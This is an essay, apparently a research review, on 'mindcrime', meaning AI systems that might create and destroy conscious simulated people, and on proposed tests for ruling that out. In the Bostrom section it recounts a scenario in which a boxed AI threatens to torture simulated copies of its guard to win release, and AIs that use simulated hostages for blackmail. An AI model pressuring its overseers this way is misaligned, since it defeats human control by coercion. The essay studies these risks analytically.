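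A test that looks excellent on a random sample of programs can fail almost every time in use, even if the AI isn't malicious or aware that it has found a loophole. Suppose the test wrongly clears one in a million of the models that are people. If the AI generates ten million such models while looking for the best predictor of Anna, about ten will pass. They probably predict her better than the harmless models do, so the AI picks one of them.

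One reader suggested splitting a calculation into small units, none of which models anything that thinks, and then combining the results. He wasn't sure this would avoid the moral problem, and it wouldn't, because every program consists of small harmless steps, including one that simulates a brain. If a test clears any model that stores up to a thousand numbers, an AI can connect a billion such models into a system the test shouldn't clear. The limit must apply to the connected models as a whole.

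### Tests that readers proposed

Phil Goetz made the most detailed attempt in January 2010, in *Outline of a lower bound for consciousness*. It concerns AIs that store their knowledge as assertions about symbols, such as "Anna is irritable". Goetz observed that a small set of assertions can often describe something other than what its designer intended. A model of two companies in a dispute might equally well describe two animals in a mating ritual. Adding assertions rules out some of these accidental interpretations. Goetz proposed that we need not consider a system conscious until only one interpretation is left.

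This leads to a number. A system with *s* symbols has about *s*! ways of exchanging them, and each assertion makes it less likely that a given exchange still fits the facts. If *p* is the number of predicates (properties and relations such as "is irritable") and *a* the number of assertions, Goetz finds that a single interpretation is likely to remain only when

*s* ln *s* − *s* < *a* ln(*p*) / 2.

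For a human-like vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and an estimated 11,279 predicates, this gives 105,242 assertions, though the essay's overview says about a million. Anything with fewer assertions would be safe to run.

A reader objected that he owned 180 white Go stones and knew the same things about each of them. He could exchange them in his mind in 180! ways without making any of his beliefs false, so by Goetz's criterion he wasn't conscious. Goetz replied that a mind doesn't keep separate symbols for things it thinks about in exactly the same way, but conceded that he hadn't worked this into the mathematics and that doing so might change the results drastically.

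A deeper problem is that a nonperson predicate has to establish that nobody is there, and Goetz's test isn't meant to do that. Goetz claimed that we needn't worry about a system with several interpretations, because whatever pleases it under one may be agony under another, but he didn't claim that it has no experiences. The same reader answered that the many possible minds would probably want similar things, and that having a lot of people to please is no excuse for giving up. Whoever is right, neither argument shows that such a system has no experiences.

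Another reader proposed clearing anything that can't learn. He reasoned that we discover what a creature likes by seeing what it does more of, so something that can't learn either isn't sentient or is as likely to enjoy what we do to it as to hate it. The second possibility makes the test unsound. The test would also clear a copy of Anna's brain whose connections are frozen. She would form no lasting memories, but he gave no reason to think she would feel no pain while the simulation ran.

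Some readers wanted to restrict the kind of computation. One thought it might be enough to limit simulations to push-down automata, machines whose only unlimited memory is a stack from which they can remove only the top item. This restriction matters in theory, where memory has no bounds. In practice, every brain emulation would have a fixed amount of memory, and a push-down automaton can imitate any machine with fixed memory, so the limit would not exclude any emulated person.

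A ban on repeatedly applying the same function is more promising. Its proposer thought it would at least let us "safely do one or two matrix multiplications". That may well be true of small matrices. But an AI can write out a loop of a thousand rounds as a thousand separate steps, so the test would also have to limit the number of steps.

The most defensible proposals all rely on the size of the computation. Hertel defines χ (chi) as the smallest number of steps in which any program can become conscious. If χ exists, a test can clear every run of fewer than χ steps without error. Nobody knows the value of χ, or whether a program that becomes conscious in χ steps would need a future supercomputer or could run on an early smartphone.

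### Theories that would clear every computer

If no program could be conscious, none of this would be necessary. A test that cleared every program would then be both sound and complete. Undecidability would not be an obstacle, because a property that no program has is trivial to check for.

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created, consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. In Hertel's summary of the case against conscious software, a computer that models a brain need not acquire the brain's experiences, just as the floor of a data centre doesn't get wet when its computers model rainfall.

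The theory is less reassuring about hardware. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts his objection that a large enough version of a simple circuit for decoding an error-correcting code would be far more conscious than a human. Tononi sent him a rebuttal whose title refers to "the conscious grid". A designer who relied on this theory would have to test the chips, and might find that some were conscious whatever program they ran.

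Biological naturalism, a view associated with the philosopher John Searle, holds that consciousness is a biological process like digestion. On this view, a simulated brain feels nothing, just as a simulated stomach digests nothing. Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* discusses biology as a possible requirement and notes that Chalmers mentioned carbon-based biology as a candidate in 2023. If the requirement is real, every model of Anna on a silicon computer is safe, however detailed. But someone has to show that biology is necessary, not just that every conscious being we know of is biological.

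*Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) tries to rule out conscious programs more directly. It argues that a Turing machine can run any algorithm, but consciousness is awareness and not an algorithm, so no Turing machine can run it. Functionalists, who think a mind consists in what its parts do and not in what they are made of, would reject the premise that consciousness is not an algorithm. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) defends the opposite conclusion from the standpoint of theoretical computer science. Hertel cites a 2018 summary of interviews with 33 AI researchers, only one of whom believed machines would never be conscious. The interviews show what people in the field expect, but those people have no special way of knowing whether machines can be conscious.

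Functionalists have the stronger argument about replacing neurons one by one, since it is hard to say when or why Anna's experience would fade. But the argument only supports the claim that a simulation has experiences if it preserves much of her brain's organisation. A designer can't use it to work out how much an AI can leave out before the simulation is no longer a person, and a useful nonperson predicate has to determine that.

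A test can be no more certain than the theory behind it. Suppose a designer is 90 per cent sure that digital computers can't be conscious, and lets an AI run a billion detailed simulations of people. If the theory is wrong, it is wrong about all of them, so the designer has accepted a one-in-ten chance of a billion victims.

This is a reason to change how an AI combines its tests. Yudkowsky's rule was that a model may run if any one test clears it, which is fine when each test is known to be sound. When the tests rest on rival theories of consciousness, it is safer to require all of them to clear the model. That rule keeps any model that is a person from running, as long as one of the theories is right and its test applies it correctly, even if nobody knows which theory that is. The designers would still have to leave out panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some degree,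 or the AI could run no models. They would also need a functionalist test for detailed models of people, which nobody has.

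## Later work on mindcrime, 2012 to 2026

Later writers worked more on where simulated people might appear than on a test to detect them. Alex Altair's *Computation Hazards* (2012) collected LessWrong's ideas on the subject under the term "computation hazard", which means a large harm that can come from the sheer amount of computing a machine does. Altair credited Yudkowsky's 2008 post with the first example.

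Yudkowsky had written about an AI that acts in the world. Altair applied the argument to predictors, which forecast what comes next, and oracles, which answer questions. Many people considered these systems safer because they only give information. But if someone asks either kind of system how an engineer will respond to a new contract, the easiest way to answer may be to simulate the engineer's mind and end the simulation once the answer is ready. Preventing an AI from acting in the world therefore does not protect any people it simulates.

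Altair also worried that a program could create people by testing every possible program. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of scientific reasoning from the 1960s, does this to explain data, and some of the programs it tests would be people. A commenter doubted that anyone could test even 10<sup>1000</sup> programs by brute force, even after turning the galaxy into computers. That is roughly the number of programs 3,300 bits long, the length of about 400 characters of text. Altair agreed that the case was unrealistic. A short program can produce something elaborate if it runs long enough, but the commenter expected practical search methods to avoid such programs. An AI is much more likely to create people when it is searching for a model of a person.

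Altair noticed before Butnaru did that a test might create a person while checking for one, for instance by modelling a person for comparison. His examples of safe computations included squaring the numbers from 1 to 100 and anything that soon repeats itself. He also suggested rejecting any program that contains the equivalent of the human genome. This rule would miss a whole-brain emulation, which doesn't need a genome.

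### Bostrom's other motives

The problem got its usual name from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, Bostrom listed mind crime with two other ways a superintelligence project could end in disaster. The other two are that the AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers never intended, and that it converts much of the universe into equipment for pursuing a goal.

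In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI creates people by accident while trying to predict them. Bostrom described AIs that might create them on purpose. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gave the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. Bostrom also considered an AI that threatens to mistreat simulated people to blackmail someone outside, or creates them to make outsiders wonder whether they are simulations too. Stuart Armstrong had combined these two motives in a 2010 LessWrong post, in which an AI locked in a box threatens to torture millions of copies of its guard and asks how the guard can be sure of not being one of them.

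A nonperson predicate helps an AI that is trying not to create people, but it is no defence against blackmail, because an AI that wants hostages has no reason to use it. Designers would have to prevent this kind of mind crime as they would any other deliberate harm, by giving the AI better goals or keeping it under control.

### Four ways to create people by accident

Yudkowsky returned to accidental cases in Arbital's *Mindcrime*. He probably wrote the undated article between 2014 and 2017, since it uses Bostrom's term and, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Arbital closed in 2017. The May 2021 date on LessWrong's copy of the introduction is only the date of the latest edit.

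Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI might need to model humans even for ordinary jobs. To follow the instructions for a toaster oven, for example, it has to work out what the writer meant. A shallow model of the writer is surely enough for that, so the example is better evidence that an AI will model minds often than that it will model them in detail.

An AI might also model whole alien civilizations, either to explain why humans have never seen aliens or because it suspects that aliens are running it inside a simulation. If it worked through their history in enough detail, it could create some of them. Yudkowsky's second reason for forbidding this was that the model might contain a hostile superintelligence. This is probably the easiest of the four routes to close, since few useful tasks require a detailed model of aliens.

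The AI's own machinery might also contain people. Yudkowsky imagined that the most efficient program for allocating memory among a group of computers might be an agent with a model of itself. If it couldn't feel pleasure or pain, it wouldn't suffer, but it would die when the AI replaced it. He offered no evidence that such an agent would do the job better, and existing programs allocate memory without modeling themselves.

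The remaining route to mindcrime is the AI's modeling of its own possible successors. Some people would accept creating one conscious AI if it saved the world, but Yudkowsky expected fewer of them to accept creating trillions that lived briefly while the AI compared designs.

Phil Goetz complained in the comments that Arbital used "sapient" and "sentient" interchangeably. If intelligence is enough to give a being moral standing, he argued, then building any intelligent AI is mindcrime, whatever it simulates. His complaint matters most for the memory program, which might be intelligent enough to understand itself and yet feel nothing. In that case, whether anyone has died depends on whether moral standing requires sapience or sentience.

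Yudkowsky observed that an AI in a world of seven billion people could run far more than seven billion models of them, since a thousand hypotheses about each person would make seven trillion. He thought the result could be orders of magnitude worse than the Holocaust, or than "all human tragedy to date". No calculation supports this comparison, which depends on how many models an efficient AI would run and how many of them would be people.

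Even so, Yudkowsky did not call this harm an astronomical disaster, because humanity would still have its future. The EA Forum's summary, by contrast, lists mind crime among failures that result in existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky's description seems more accurate, because an AI could do all this harm and still serve everyone outside it extremely well. In *Mindcrime: Introduction*, he wrote that this makes the problem different from almost all others in AI alignment, which concern what the AI does to the outside world. He suggested calling it "mindgenocide", which he thought sounded less like Orwell.

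Yudkowsky also said that "literally nobody" discussed the problem outside MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. David Krueger replied that it was popular in television science fiction such as *Westworld* and *Black Mirror*. Ryan Carey said that utilitarians and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had discussed it under some other name. Yudkowsky was exaggerating, but neither Krueger nor Carey pointed to a body of research.

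### What each response would cost

In 2008 Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about finding a nonperson predicate. A draft of the Arbital article, preserved in the revision history at LessWrong, described him as "currently pessimistic" about finding one in time, though still willing to work on it. The final version omits that sentence, but calls a good predicate very hard to find and lists other ways of dealing with the problem.

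One approach is to build an AI that doesn't model minds, or models them only in some narrow way that its designers are confident is safe. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a broader case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which gives mind crime one short paragraph. They were more worried that an AI which understands people will learn to please them. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts think the design looks excellent. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement, their approval is good evidence that the design works. But if the AI has a model of the experts, it may have found a bad design that appeals to them.

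The drawback is that such an AI is hard to use. A transit system is for people, so even a description of the task gives the AI information about them, and Kumar and Garrabrant noted that puzzles contain information about whoever set them. They also wondered how anyone would use a machine that could only prove theorems or manufacture things atom by atom to create a better future. They thought an AI trained in artificial virtual worlds would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers trained today's most capable systems on human text, so anyone who took this advice now would have to do without them.

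A less drastic option is a nonperson predicate that clears just enough programs for one very important task. If the task were to design a vaccine, the predicate would have to clear models of proteins and cells, but it could return "don't know" for every model of Anna. The AI could then design the vaccine but couldn't use a detailed model of Anna to predict whether she would agree to take it. Designers would also have to choose the task in advance and correctly guess which models it required.

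Another option is to let the AI create a few people, but store them all and keep them happy. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) give an idea of the cost of storage, although they were writing about AI systems, not people simulated inside them. They suggest saving the final state of the most advanced AIs, and consider around 0.1 per cent of the budget a reasonable amount to spend on this. If that is too expensive, developers can keep what they need to reconstruct the final state exactly, such as the trained model, its inputs and the random numbers it used.

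Storing the simulated people is easier than giving them lives, which would mean running them again. Trillions of full lifetimes would require far more computing than the short runs that produced the predictions. Keeping them happy also conflicts with the reason for creating them. An AI predicting how Anna will react to a death in her family needs a model that grieves, because one that always felt fine would predict her badly.

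Yudkowsky also listed the option of ignoring the problem until humanity is ready to spread to other stars, to avoid lowering the chance of a vast future. But by his own comparison, the harm could exceed all the suffering in history. He added that the plan might backfire if we are in a simulation ourselves, presumably because whoever runs it might treat us as we treat the people in our simulations.

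The last option is to solve the philosophical problem first. This would harm nobody, but Yudkowsky wanted an answer within a couple of decades, which would mean by the mid-2030s, and precise enough that an AI could find no loopholes in it. If powerful AI arrives before then, its designers will have to pick another option.

### Simulated people and the law

Bostrom and Shulman discuss people inside an AI directly, though they cite Bostrom's book for the idea and not Yudkowsky's post. They tentatively suggest that regulators may need to monitor an AI's private thoughts, because it could create people within its own mind and abuse them. The inspector might be a digital mind that searches a private computer, reports any crime and then forgets everything it saw. It would still have to recognise a person, so the authorities would need the same test that the designers couldn't write.

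They also propose that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* had suggested the reverse, that if every possible person already exists somewhere in a multiverse, simulating one might be like looking through a window, and ending the simulation like closing your eyes. This would excuse too much, because a multiverse that contained every possible simulated Anna would presumably also contain every possible murder victim, and nobody thinks that makes murder harmless.

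Even a perfect nonperson predicate wouldn't resolve one of their worries, that an AI might violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking" if it built a detailed and accurate model of that person's inner life from their public behaviour. The predicate could establish that the model of Anna isn't a person, but Anna herself might still object to it.

### Novelists and language models

Language models have made these questions less remote. They learn to predict the next word of human writing, which means predicting the people who wrote it, and they can play almost any character a user describes. In 2008, Yudkowsky held that the only conscious beings involved in a chatbot are the people who wrote the original text. This is convincing for a program that shuffles stored sentences, but whether it holds for a language model depends on what happens inside the network, which can't be determined from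 the text alone.

*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* (Nox ML, 2023) is about characters in writers' heads rather than language models, and it doesn't mention Yudkowsky's post. Nox ML reports that a character they wrote had something like emotions and beliefs, and a little imagined sensation. Some process also decided what the character did next, though it skipped the time between scenes and sometimes replayed one. Nox ML found nothing missing that would show the character wasn't a person. Limited sensation doesn't show it, because blind people are people, and neither do gaps in time, because a simulated human would still be a person if the computer skipped an afternoon. The essay concludes that good novelists probably create and kill people regularly, and Nox ML has given up creating such characters.

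One reader, who had a strong sense of *becoming* a character while imagining it, thought only one person was ever present. The reader compared a novelist to a robot that can run one mind at a time and carries ten others on drives in its backpack. The reader also argued that if a character really were someone else, it would sometimes mishear the person imagining it, get distracted or refuse to talk. Nox ML replied that if a conscious AI simulated you as part of its main process, you would still be a person.

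That reply shows that one person could exist inside another, but not that novelists' characters are examples. The search for a missing ingredient is inconclusive too, because it mostly covers one difference at a time, and a character may lack continuous thought, a full set of senses and any attention of its own all at once. It also relies on the undefended assumption that "something like" an emotion is close enough to the real thing.

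The reader's objection is harder to make about a language model. When a novelist imagines a frightened character, the novelist might be the one feeling the fear, but it isn't clear that a language model has anyone in that position. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account that treats the Assistant its users talk to as a persona and leaves open whether there is any source of agency outside that persona. Anthropic's stated interest is in predicting and controlling AI behaviour, but the answer would also matter for the problem of simulated people. Bostrom and Shulman say that a contented digital actor may play a character in pain, provided the performance doesn't create an inner model that suffers without the actor noticing, but there is no such actor if nothing exists outside the persona.

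Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), gave a reason to doubt that there is a definite character either. They described a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the model's last reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. This resembles the efficient model in Yudkowsky's Arbital article, which works with probabilities over many possible versions of a person without running any particular one. Yudkowsky thought that even such a model might be a person.

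It is easier to measure how well such models predict real people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou, Aaron Shaw and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then had a language model answer questions as each of them. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This social science study doesn't address whether the simulations could be conscious.

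An AI can evidently predict many of Anna's opinions from a two-hour conversation, without a detailed copy of her brain. This counts against the idea that useful prediction requires a second Anna, but it counts less against Yudkowsky's claim, which was about the most accurate model possible. Survey answers are also easier to predict than what she will say in an argument on Monday morning. And although the record of each person was small, the network that used it was much too large for any test based on a thousand stored numbers to certify that it was not a person.

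The same ability is relevant to a dispute in the comments on Yudkowsky's Arbital article. A commenter whom others call Paul, apparently Christiano, imagined an AI that could predict how Yudkowsky would answer questions like "Might X constitute mindcrime?" The AI would only have to flag doubtful cases, and could ask a human about those. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained to give good answers might easily simulate trillions of versions of him in the process. Paul thought a crude understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough to avoid the worst offences, since the AI wouldn't need much insight to see that he would object to a literal simulation of himself.

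Language models give Paul's side some support, because they can describe Yudkowsky's views on simulated people reasonably well and nobody built them to do it by running copies of him. But Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI could have a record of many of his opinions and still be unable to apply them to a particular program. That difficulty remains when a user asks a language model whether one of its own characters is a person. The model can repeat what philosophers have written, but it has no established way to check the answer against what its own network is doing.
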